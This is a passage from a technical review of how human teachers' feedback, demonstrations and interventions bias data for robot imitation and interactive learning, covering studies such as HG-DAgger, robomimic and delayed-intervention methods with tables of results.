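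STEADY mainly fixes differences in how people use the scale. It keeps old ratings in its groups, so it adjusts slowly if a person becomes more generous. A method that compares each rating with the average of the latest 20 should adjust faster, but it scored 6.1 points lower than STEADY. One likely reason is that the recent average rises during a run of good moves, so an ordinary good move then counts as bad.

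### Screen agents and short sessions

Most of these learners were drawings on a screen. If people praise or punish the same step depending on what a virtual dog did before, that is enough to show that an algorithm can't simply assume feedback is independent of the learner's policy. Screen experiments are less useful for estimating how large the effect will be with a robot. A slider that runs from electric shocks to treats may invite harsher responses than a "bad" button on a robot arm, and people may respond differently to a robot because it can drop things or hurt someone.

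Neither of the two studies that used physical robots recorded newcomers whose feedback was changing a robot in front of them, which is the situation a household robot would face. The TurtleBot learned from live feedback, but only from an expert, while the button-pressing robot's 90 ordinary teachers rated recordings and never saw it respond. People who can also demonstrate the task or take the controls may use praise differently from those who can only give feedback.

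The sessions were also too short to show how people's feedback changes over weeks. In the dog experiments, all the game days took place in one sitting. Yu and colleagues repeated each clip only once, so that participants wouldn't notice the repetition, and they acknowledge that their results don't cover long-term change. Two ratings of a clip can show that a person's standard has moved, but not whether it will settle, keep moving or return to its earlier level the next day.

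## Experiments on people who choose and perform demonstrations

A person who demonstrates a task chooses which situation to start from, such as where a nut lies on the table, and how to move from there. Behaviour cloning assumes that the starting situations are a fair sample of what the robot will meet and that the movements are a sample of how the person normally does the task. Experiments with human demonstrators contradict both assumptions.

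### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were only performing a task with people who were trying to teach it. The teachers acted in ways that made their goal easier to infer, as when someone walks on the grass to show a robot that it may do so too.

Whether such a bias helps depends on the learner. If a person walks on the grass in all five demonstrations, that is good evidence that the robot may walk there. But someone with no preference would choose the grass five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so a robot that treats the demonstrations as ordinary behaviour will infer that the person likes the grass. A cloned policy copies the habit without inferring anything, so if an operator lifts the nut 20 cm to emphasise that it must clear a 5 cm peg, the robot will lift it 20 cm on every attempt.

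Ho, Littman and colleagues found that even a standard inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithm, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching, learned better from people who were trying to teach a task than from people who were simply doing it. So the bias in teaching demonstrations can help a learner that infers the goal behind the movements, but it is more likely to harm one that copies the movements themselves.

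### Which examples people choose

Sena and Howard (2019) note in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* that the best possible teacher needs the fewest examples because the examples are chosen deliberately and so are not i.i.d. Suppose a robot has to learn the width of the widest object its hand can grasp, objects range from 0 to 20 cm wide, and the true limit is 10 cm. With ten random objects, the gap between the widest that fits and the narrowest that doesn't averages about 3.6 cm, and the limit could be anywhere in that gap. A teacher who knows the limit can narrow the gap to 2 mm with two objects, 9.9 cm and 10.1 cm wide.

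Khan, Mutlu and Zhu studied how people teach this concept in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011). *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021) reports that none of the participants used the optimal strategy. Some began with clear cases and moved towards borderline ones, whereas a random sampler would have mixed the two. Starting with easy examples, known as curriculum learning, can be sensible because two borderline objects on either side of the limit may differ more in colour or weight than in width. A robot that doesn't yet know which property matters could draw the wrong conclusion from them.

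*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) used the same principle to guide teachers. Its 26 participants used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle to a fixed goal. In the task, the cube starts at a random point on a 30 cm line, so an i.i.d. sampler would have spread the starting positions evenly along it. Participants instead placed the cube and the gripper wherever they thought most useful and gave ten successful demonstrations. The robot chose the starting positions for the next ten. Participants then chose again, first for ten more demonstrations of the same task and then for ten of a harder task with a second obstacle.

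For one group, the robot's requests went from easy to hard. After one complete demonstration, it asked for another that started about as far from the goal as a point near the end of the first. Each later request was based on an earlier point in the first demonstration. Between requests, the robot practised from various positions, favouring those from which it succeeded sometimes, but less than 70 per cent of the time. The other group worked with EARLY, an algorithm that requests demonstrations where the robot's predictions of reward are most uncertain.

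The easy-to-hard group spent about 60 per cent less time on the guided demonstrations and had a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11. Afterwards, 53.8 per cent of this group reported choosing positions of increasing difficulty themselves. The table gives median success rates for robots trained on the demonstrations people chose without guidance.

| Measure | Easy-to-hard group | EARLY group |
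|---|---|---|
| Change from before to after guidance, same task | +15 points | 0 points |
| After guidance, same task | 90% | 0% |
| After guidance, new task | 45% | 0% |

The last two rows mix the effects of the teacher and the algorithm, because each group's demonstrations trained a different algorithm. When Hou and Eiben gave both algorithms demonstrations by the same expert, the easy-to-hard algorithm reached 100 per cent on the first task and EARLY only about 40 per cent. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if both groups had taught equally well. The change within the easy-to-hard group is better evidence of improved teaching, but practice with the joystick may have contributed, because no group went without guidance. Nobody taught the harder task before the guidance, so the 45 per cent does not show that better teaching transferred.

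Easy-to-hard demonstrations suit a robot that practises from each starting position in turn, but they could harm a policy cloned from them. Suppose the first of ten demonstrations starts at one tenth of the full distance from the goal, the second at two tenths, and so on. All ten cover the last tenth of the route, but only one covers the first tenth, where every real attempt begins.

### Change over repeated sessions

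Researchers usually test continual learning, in which a robot has to learn new things without losing old ones, on fixed collections of images with one label per object. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, had 40 students teach a real robot instead. In each of five sessions, a participant taught it five household objects by naming them on a tablet and saving images of them, then asked it to point to objects on the table. Half the participants taught a robot whose software forgot earlier objects, and half taught one that retained them. In the last session, the robots that forgot correctly found 26 per cent of the requested objects, compared with 55 per cent for those that retained them.

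The data the participants produced differed greatly from a standard dataset. They used three different names for the apple and 14 for one red cup. Ten participants used the same name for at least two objects, and seven gave one object more than one name. Eighteen retaught an object from the current session after the robot misidentified it, which happened in 46 of the 200 sessions.

This reteaching makes the data depend on the robot's errors. An i.i.d. sampler would give an easy object and a hard one the same expected number of images, whereas these teachers gave more to the objects the robot got wrong. The extra images may help it tell similar objects apart. They would mislead a robot that took the number of images as a sign of how common an object is in the home. Only six participants went back to objects from earlier sessions, even though half of the robots were forgetting them. (The paper's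 discussion puts this at 45 per cent, but that is the proportion who retaught objects from the current session.)

The evidence that teaching styles changed over the five sessions is limited. Neither the amount of reteaching nor the number of times people returned to teaching within a session changed significantly. The exception was a small group with programming experience who taught the forgetful robot. They saved an average of 9.1 images per object in the fourth session and 11.5 in the fifth, while participants without that experience saved 3.7 and 3.1. The experienced group may have been trying to make up for the forgetting, but their robots were no more accurate.

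People's skill at controlling a robot can change much faster. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) strapped a robotic hand to the forearm of each of 44 people. The wearer moved the arm, the hand closed by itself around a tool, and the wearer nodded to switch the tool on. Participants completed five tasks, such as drilling a hole and lighting candles, in three successive trials. The average time for all five fell by 23.3 per cent, from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. The change between the second and third trials was not statistically significant.

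This study measures how well participants controlled the hand, not how well they could teach it, because its policy had finished training before they arrived and nothing they did changed it. A similar improvement would still matter if people were recording demonstrations, because behaviour cloning would give the most weight to the least practised attempt. A robot that records at a fixed rate collects more data from slow attempts, so with these times the first trial would supply 39 per cent of the recorded moments and the third only 30 per cent.

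People also may not have reached their limit when their times levelled off after the second trial. Four users with between half an hour and more than 30 hours of experience competed for the best time and averaged 58 seconds. They shared strategies and included the system's developer, so the comparison is only rough. But an engineer who waits for an operator's times to level off before recording could still be recording a beginner.

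### What the operator sees

The quality of a demonstration depends on what the operator sees as well as on practice. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated five-fingered hand that followed their own hand movements. Six saw the hand's real shape, which hid part of the scene. Six saw only coloured points at its joints and fingertips, and the other six saw the same points with colour only on the thumb and index finger. Each novice made 100 attempts, and four experts did the same while seeing the real shape.

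The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, repeating the training with five different samples. One type of policy observed depth-camera images and the robot's joint positions. The other observed only the points on the hand and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy put the mug in the box within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

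| What the operators saw | Operators' success | Camera policy | Point policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: real shape | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices: all points coloured | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices: thumb and index finger coloured | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts: real shape | 90% | 62% | 70% |

Colouring only the thumb and index finger gave the most successful demonstrations, 441 out of 600, compared with 320 for the real shape. But novices differed so much from one another that this gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the gap for significance, and with six people in each group, it may be partly due to chance.

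Surprisingly, the most successful novice group produced the worst novice data for the camera policy but the best, by one percentage point, for the point policy. Switching from the camera policy to the point policy added 11 percentage points for this group, and the gain appeared in all five samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that operators act on cues that the policy may lack, such as what the operator sees by leaning over to look behind the peg.

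That explanation doesn't fit every group. The operators with all points coloured also saw the points that the policy received, yet their data gained nothing from the switch, while the data from operators who saw the real hand gained about 9 points. The five samples came from the same six people in each group, so they can't show whether other novices would produce the same ranking. Even so, the reversal gives engineers a reason to test a new display by training the policy they intend to use, since a count of successful demonstrations could favour the wrong display.

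### Showing teachers what the robot has learned

Some researchers try to improve how people teach robots instead of correcting the data afterwards. Sena and Howard argue that people choose poor examples because they misjudge what the robot has already learned, stopping too early when they overestimate it and repeating themselves when they underestimate it.

In their first experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area. In one condition, after every demonstration, a screen showed the robot's predicted paths from 140 test positions, with successful paths in green and failures in red. The participant could then demonstrate from a red area. The researchers measured teaching efficiency, the share of test positions the robot had learned divided by the number of demonstrations.

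Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without the display and 13.4 per cent with it. The paper calls this an improvement of about 180 per cent, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, an increase of 76 per cent. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference. Every participant worked under all three conditions, so if everyone began without the display, practice could explain some of the gain.

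A map of every possible path is impractical for more complex tasks. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. Each worker taught it in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The groups differed in what the robot did between demonstrations.

| What the robot did between demonstrations | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations, whole group | Positions left unlearned per session |
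|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 18 |
| Repeated the task at the position just shown | 13.9% | 51 | 23 |
| Tried the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 31 |
| Tried positions chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 39 | 18 |

Teachers gave almost no redundant demonstrations when the robot tried the corners and centre of the tray. When it repeated the position just shown, they learned little about the rest of the tray, although the repetition did help them notice when they had demonstrated on the wrong plant. Teachers who chose the test positions themselves did little better than those without feedback, so being able to test the robot is not enough if people don't know what to test.

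However, the group with the highest efficiency also left the most positions unlearned. Stopping early can raise the efficiency score, since a robot that learns 25 positions from one demonstration scores 25 per cent, while one that learns 90 from five scores 18 per cent. Limited time was probably another reason positions were left unlearned. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so a round of five took more than two of the 15 minutes. An engineer who needs the whole tray covered would have to allow longer sessions or test fewer positions. Sena and Howard did not test whether people still chose better examples once the feedback had stopped.

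### Scoring the choice of examples

Aoyama and Howard did test this using machine teaching, which starts from the robot's learning algorithm and works out which examples would teach it best. Their robot was a simulated pendulum whose motor torque depended on two unknown numbers, one multiplying a function of its angle and the other multiplying its speed. Each example paired a state with the correct torque and gave one equation, so two examples were enough to solve for both numbers.

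Two similar examples give nearly the same equation, and a small error in either torque then causes a large error in the result. Represent each example by an arrow whose components are the quantities that the two unknown numbers multiply. If both arrows have length 1, $\omega$ is the angle between them, and the torques have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in the two numbers is

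$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\sin^2\omega}$$

when the learner applies no penalty to large parameters. The error is smallest when the arrows are at right angles. At 30 degrees it is four times as large, and at 10 degrees about 33 times as large. The researchers turned this into a score of $100\,|\sin\omega|$, so right angles score 100 and an angle of 30 degrees scores 50. The score depends only on the chosen states. The computer can therefore calculate it without knowing the skill, which in practice may exist only in the teacher's head.

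The guidance worked as follows:

1. A participant watched the movement that the pendulum should learn.
2. The participant used sliders to choose two states, each made up of an angle and a speed.
3. The computer displayed the score, and the participant could revise the states as often as desired.
4. The computer supplied the torques, with some random error, and the robot learned from the two examples.

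The 32 participants first taught two skills without guidance: a steady swing and a quick movement without overshoot. One group then taught the first skill again with the score, while a control group repeated it without the score. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without the score.

While the score was on screen, the quality of the guided group's examples rose by 39 points and the control group's fell by 4. The robot's error fell more in the guided group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). When the score disappeared, the guided group was only 3 points above its starting level on the same skill. On the second skill, for which nobody had received guidance, the guided group was 35 points above its starting level, while the control group was 1 point below (p = 0.029).

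It is unclear why people would apply a lesson to a new skill but lose it on the skill where they learned it. They may have understood the principle and found it easier to apply to the second skill, or one of the two results may be due to chance in a small sample. Replication would help decide between these explanations. The experiment shows that a score can help people choose better examples, but it did not test whether a score helps people carry them out better, because participants never had to perform a movement.

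### Feedback after each demonstration

Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, addressed the performance itself. Operators often complete a task but move jerkily or push the arm to its limits, and nobody notices until someone reviews the dataset. Their system comments on each attempt, or episode, soon after it ends:

1. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, examines camera frames taken every 2.5 seconds. It estimates which part of the task the robot is doing and how much is complete.
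2. A separate program looks in the movement data for jerky motion, stalls, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the robot's limits. The researchers set the thresholds from expert demonstrations.
3. The system matches each problem to the part of the task in which it occurred.
4. A language model tells the operator what went wrong, where it happened and what to change next time.

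The researchers first checked the system against expert review of 100 recorded episodes. It caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes as failures. Feedback arrived about 43 seconds after an episode, or 20 seconds if the analysis began while the operator was still working. An expert reviewer took about 15 seconds, so the system saves expert labour but makes the operator wait longer.

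Three novices then controlled a humanoid robot. In a task that involved passing an object from one hand to the other, the novice who received feedback succeeded in 86.7 per cent of 30 episodes, while the two who received none succeeded in 66.7 and 53.3 per cent. Only one person received feedback, so the difference could reflect individual ability. The result is also partly circular, because success meant making no more than three errors, and the system that gave the feedback also counted the errors. The researchers did not train a policy on the demonstrations or test the operators after the feedback ended.

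Teaching operators to avoid everything the system penalises also carries a risk. The system treats backtracking as a fault, and backtracking is often wasted motion, but a cloned policy needs examples of recovery, such as backing away from a jammed nut and trying again. Feedback that removes these examples could make the policy worse even though the dataset looks better. Before using such a system, an engineer should compare policies trained on demonstrations collected with and without it, starting some of the tests from states in which something has already gone wrong.

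## Experiments on people who take over from a robot that is learning

DAgger relies on a teacher to label the states that the robot reaches, but people find this hard. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) points out that in versions where control switches constantly between the person and the policy, the robot starts to oscillate and the person struggles to give useful corrections. DART (Laskey et al., 2017) instead adds noise to the operator's commands during ordinary demonstrations, so the recordings show the operator recovering from the resulting deviations. This is also laborious, because the operator has to control a noisy robot and the engineer has to find a suitable noise level.

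In 2019, Kelly and colleagues let the operator decide when to step in. Their method, HG-DAgger (HG stands for human-gated), works as follows:

1. The robot trains a first policy on complete demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy while an operator watches.
3. When the operator expects a failure, he or she takes the controls, steers the robot back to safety and returns control.
4. The operator's actions join the training set, but the robot's own actions do not.
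5. The robot trains a new policy on all the data, and the operator supervises that one.

These corrections can be very effective. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) used the method on eight tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots, including inserting a peg and making popcorn. The average success rate rose from 25.6 per cent to 93.9 per cent after training on 100 attempts with corrections, but only to 58.3 per cent after training on 100 additional demonstrations.

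### How the operator selects the data

Corrections are not a random sample of the robot's mistakes. The share of takeovers that begin in state $s$ is

$$p(s) \propto d_\pi(s)\,g(s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the robot reaches the state under its policy $\pi$, and $g(s)$ is the probability that the operator takes over there. Suppose a robot bumps the peg as often as it slowly tilts the nut, and the operator reacts to 90 per cent of the bumps but only 10 per cent of the tilts. The dataset will then contain nine times as many corrections for bumps. Retraining changes $d_\pi$, and the operator's attention and trust change $g$, so the distribution shifts for two reasons at once.

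In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a robot on three simulated tasks. They tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, but their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Every participant's corrections were also less efficient, relative to the shortest possible solution, than that person's demonstrations. One likely reason is that a correction starts in an awkward position that the operator did not choose.

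The timing of takeovers is partly predictable. In a study with a real robot, *MILE* (2025) found that people intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. A model of when and how people intervene predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. A robot could therefore estimate part of $g$ instead of assuming it is constant.

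Many current policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, and Wang and Kantor discard any recorded correction shorter than that sequence. If a policy predicts 16 actions at 20 per second, this rule removes every correction shorter than 0.8 seconds, so quick, early corrections are the most likely to be discarded.

### A threshold for taking over

Operators also differ in how much error they tolerate before they act. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, represent this by a threshold $\alpha$. The operator takes over at step $t$ when

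$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c^*(s_i,a_i)$ is the operator's private judgement of how bad the robot's action was at step $i$, and $w$ is the number of earlier steps the operator still considers. A higher $\alpha$ means a later takeover.

Suppose the cost of each step is the nut's tilt in degrees and $w = 3$, so the sum covers the current step and the three before it.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
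|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

An attentive operator with $\alpha = 3$ takes over at step 5 and straightens a nut that has tilted by 2 degrees. A distracted operator with $\alpha = 20$ takes over at step 9. By then the nut has jammed at 8 degrees, and the operator has to lift it off and start again. The robot learns to free a jammed nut but gets no example of the small adjustment that would have prevented the jam.

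If the nut suddenly tilted by 25 degrees, both operators would react immediately. A constant tilt of half a degree would give a sum of only 2, so neither operator would correct it, however many attempts they supervised.

Zhu and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise as the policy improves, because operators start to trust the robot to recover from minor errors and watch it less closely. They might correct a tilt in the first week but not in the fourth. A robot that treated the lack of a correction as approval would conclude that tilting had become acceptable. Praise for the same step similarly depends on how the learner behaved before.

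The evidence for this rise is weak, because the researchers produced the upward trend themselves by giving the experts a higher target threshold as training went on. Some delays did occur naturally during data collection, when experts failed to react in time or waited to see whether the robot would recover. Trust could also fall. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a person who has corrected a robot may assume that it won't make the same mistake twice. If it does, the person might start intervening earlier.

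### Working out which actions were at fault

A takeover may reveal something about the robot's actions just before it. Spencer and colleagues used this idea in 2020 and 2022. According to Zhu and colleagues, Spencer's method treats states shortly before a takeover as bad and states without a takeover as good, and trains the policy to imitate the corrections and avoid the bad states.

This works best when the operator is prompt. Suppose the method marks the two steps before each takeover as bad. With the attentive operator these are steps 3 and 4, where the tilt began. With the distracted operator they are steps 7 and 8, so the method marks steps 3 to 6 as good even though they led to the jam. Marking eight steps would cover all the faulty ones, but also steps 1 and 2, before the robot had done anything wrong.

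A learning method can also blame robot actions that were not at fault, even when the operator takes over promptly. A driver may take over because another car has swerved, and an impatient operator may interrupt a movement that would have succeeded. The figures in *Q-OIL* imply that in roughly 30 to 48 per cent of corrections, the person's action was no better than the robot's. A single takeover is therefore weak evidence that any particular robot action was bad.

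Zhu and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). After each takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a scale from 1 (the robot has made a minor mistake) to 4 (it is too late to prevent a crash). The method uses this rating as $\alpha$ and compares short segments of driving. If a segment led to a takeover at threshold 3, its total cost was above 3. If another segment led to no takeover at threshold 2, its cost was at most 2, so the first segment must have been worse. The comparison is inconclusive if the takeover happened at threshold 2 and the segment without a takeover had a threshold of 3.

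LfDI uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a cost for each action from many such comparisons. An action that often appears in quiet segments gets a low cost even if it sometimes precedes a takeover. The method also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of the noise, which anchors the scale of the costs. It then trains the policy to imitate the expert where corrections exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

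Human experts supervised a simulated car in three traffic situations. The table compares LfDI with HG-DAgger and with Spencer and colleagues' method, which Zhu and colleagues adapted to long delays. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Result | HG-DAgger | Adapted Spencer method | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, ended early | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout, ended early | 36% | 30% | 24% |
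| Intersection, ended early | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Intersection, completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |

LfDI did much better on the highway, where the experts had intervened more than 2,200 times, but only slightly better at the intersection. Part of the highway result came from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without them, 50 per cent of LfDI's runs ended early. The experts' ratings also mattered, since the share of runs that ended early rose to 58 per cent when the researchers used the target threshold instead of the experts' own ratings. The researchers do not report how many experts took part, so the results may reflect the habits of very few people.

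To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers replaced human experts with an expert program and trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of the program's corrections. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays, a loss of about 20 per cent from short to long. Training on the long-delay data with LfDI raised the reward to 3,863, recovering about 60 per cent of the loss. A method that used direct preference comparisons did almost as well, at 3,739.

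### What a falling takeover rate means

If operators become more tolerant, they will take over less often even when the robot has not improved, which complicates the common practice of measuring progress by how often people take over. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different levels of experience supervise a robot arm that was learning to hang up a mug. Each operator supervised three rounds of 25 attempts, with retraining between rounds. The table gives the share of robot time under human control. The last column is an estimate that assumes every round contained the same amount of robot time.

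| Operator | Round 1 | All three rounds together | Rounds 2 and 3 only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The cumulative figures understate the decline because they include the first round. Even so, the share of time in control fell sharply for operator B and only a little for operator C. B may have started with a low threshold for taking over, or may have needed longer for each correction, since the share reflects time, not the number of takeovers.

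Across the eight tasks in the main experiment, takeover time per attempt fell by 72 per cent over four rounds. The policy, the operator's skill and the operator's threshold for taking over could all have changed between rounds, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Better policies probably explain at least some of the decline, since the final policies succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time without help. To measure the threshold separately, an engineer could mix in attempts by an old, unchanged policy. If the operator takes over later in those attempts than before, the threshold has risen.

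### How much good timing is worth

A takeover can also come too early. Suppose an attempt takes 200 steps and the robot has trouble only with steps 100 to 140. An operator who takes over at the start and finishes the task records 200 actions, of which 40 are useful. One who takes over at step 80 records 120, including the same 40. If each operator can record 6,000 actions in total, the first shows the difficult part 30 times and the second shows it 50 times.

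Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulation in *TimelyDAgger*. A robot could open a drawer but had trouble grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. An expert program took over at one of six fixed steps and completed the task. The researchers then trained a separate policy on the corrections from each step, using the same number of expert actions for each policy. The policy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the policy trained on takeovers at step 80. Since only the timing of the takeover differed, this is good evidence that timing matters, although the best step will depend on the task.

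The same study compared ordinary demonstrations with a rule that called in the expert program only after a failure, as a stand-in for human-gated takeovers. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and policy type, these corrections led to lower success than complete demonstrations. Ai and colleagues found the opposite with human operators, probably in part because people often anticipate a failure, whereas the rule triggered only after one. Zhao and colleagues also matched the number of expert actions, while Ai and colleagues matched the number of attempts. Together, the results suggest that corrections are better than demonstrations only if they start early enough.

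### Which recorded moments to train on

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself. Other methods keep this data but give more weight to the corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2020) balances the two kinds of data on the grounds that people tend to intervene at the bottlenecks of a task. Sirius (Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases the weights on an estimate of the operator's trust. In the version Ai and colleagues tested, half of all training samples come from corrections, up to half come from the original demonstrations, and the robot's own actions fill any remainder.

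Such weights can be large. If corrections make up 5 per cent of the recorded moments and half of the training samples, the robot trains on each corrected moment 19 times as often as on any other. This helps it learn rare recoveries, but it also gives more weight to one operator's clumsy corrections and doesn't supply corrections that nobody made.

Ai and colleagues compared four ways of using the data on two simulated tasks. A person decided when to take over, but a program carried out the corrections, so differences in human skill could not affect the movements. The figures are success rates after four rounds.

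| What the robot trained on | Fridge and radio | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections (original policy) | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| All data, equally weighted | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| All data, Sirius weights | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Separate correction added to the old policy | 19.6% | 46.8% |

In the strawberry task, training on all the data equally was far worse than using none of the new data. The robot had probably learned to repeat its own poor actions, as happens when a method treats the lack of a takeover as approval. On the other task, the same approach did nearly as well as HG-DAgger. Discarding the robot's actions was the safer choice here, but two tasks are too few to show that it always is.

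### Human-gated, robot-gated and residual correction

In robot-gated learning, the robot signals when the operator should step in, so the operator doesn't have to decide. In residual correction, the operator adds a small movement to what the robot is already doing instead of taking full control. Each arrangement biases the data differently.

| Arrangement | Who starts the correction | Action in the dataset | Likely bias |
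|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated | The operator | The operator's | Few examples of errors that the operator misses, tolerates or notices late |
| Robot-gated | The robot | The operator's | Few examples of errors that the robot makes with confidence |
| Residual | Usually the operator | A blend of the robot's and the operator's | Few examples that depart far from the robot's plan |

The losses from late takeovers in the humanoid test are an example of the human-gated bias. Human-gated corrections can also stray from the states the robot needs to learn from. Wang and Kantor note that during a long takeover, the operator may steer the robot into situations its own policy would rarely reach.

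With robot gating, the operator does not have to watch constantly, but the robot has to recognise its own mistakes. Many methods train several copies of the policy and ask for help when their predictions disagree. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator in which this signal failed. When the car in front suddenly turned, the robot needed help, but the estimated uncertainty stayed low. Later, the robot asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

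Cai and colleagues instead trained the robot to predict when an expert would intervene. With about 2,000 expert actions, their policy succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 58 and 60 per cent for two methods based on uncertainty. HG-DAgger reached 61 per cent, but that comparison is less even because it received only about 900 expert actions. The researchers limited the expert's attention time, and HG-DAgger's expert spent more than half of it watching. All the experts were trained neural networks. A human operator would have to supervise the first two drives to give the robot examples of when to ask for help, and the robot could then inherit that person's blind spots.

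A robot can also learn from the expert's correction that it asked for help at the wrong time. In the system by Zhao and colleagues, the robot asks sooner in future if the expert's first move reverses what the robot was doing, and waits longer if the expert does what the policy would have done. This addresses delay without requiring the expert to rate each takeover. In simulation, it led to better policies than a fixed threshold on both tasks used for the comparison.

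Residual correction is useful when a sudden change of control would itself cause a failure. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robots with two arms and many-jointed hands. If the operator's hand is open at takeover, the robot's hand may spring open too and drop a tool. Their system transfers only the operator's movements after the takeover, not the hand's position, which reduced the jump in commands by 99.8 per cent in one task. The operator can take over fully or make small adjustments while the policy stays in charge.

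The researchers then trained separate policies, each on the original data plus either an hour of data from one of the two modes or an hour of new demonstrations. Across three long tasks, the small adjustments generally gave the best results, followed by full takeovers. Li and colleagues say this is because the adjustments kept the robot closer to the states its own policy reaches. Each policy had only ten test runs, so the ranking of the two modes is uncertain.

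The poor result that Ai and colleagues got with a separate correction doesn't contradict this finding. They froze the old policy and trained a second network to add corrections to its output, and they suspect that some of the necessary corrections were too large for that network to learn. Li and colleagues used small corrections to collect data, but retrained the policy itself.

Blended actions are harder to interpret than full takeovers. If the robot moves right at 4 cm per second and the operator pushes left at 1 cm per second, the dataset records 3 cm per second to the right. The operator may have wanted that speed, or may have wanted the robot to stop but not pushed hard enough. In either case, a policy that imitates the record will keep three quarters of the robot's original speed. Recording the robot's proposed command next to the executed one, as Ai and colleagues do, at least preserves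 the direction and size of the operator's correction.

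## Measurements on datasets recorded by several operators

Experiments with teachers show that people differ, but they rarely show how much those differences lower the success rate of a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations together. To measure this, researchers take a dataset that lists who made each demonstration, train many policies on different parts of it, and compare how often the policies succeed.

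### Six operators at three levels of skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of tasks, recordings and code that many later studies use. For its multi-human datasets, six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task on a simulated robot. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each operator's label applies to all of their demonstrations, so a careless attempt by an experienced operator still counts as better. In the Square task, the robot places a square nut on a rod. In the easier Can task, it moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one.

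The table gives success rates on Square for two kinds of policy. One chooses each action from the current observation, and the other also uses a short history of observations.

| Training set | Current observation only | With history |
|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 56.7% | 74.0% |
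| 200 by one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones lowered the first policy's success rate by 12 percentage points and raised the second's by 7. Whether a recording is harmful therefore depends partly on the learner. This fits the theory, because operators act partly on plans that can't be inferred from a single observation. The exact figures are less certain, because each is an average over three training runs. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported the best policy from each run, which makes all the rates somewhat optimistic.

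Both policies performed better when trained on 200 demonstrations by one person than on 200 by four people. This may be because one person's demonstrations agree more with each other, but the single operator may also have been more skilled than the others.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can pick out the good actions when the data include which attempts succeeded. On Can, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, tossing the can outside the bin in the failures. Behaviour cloning with history succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time, although it imitated the failures too. Two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning from recorded data reached only 44.7 and 6.0 per cent.

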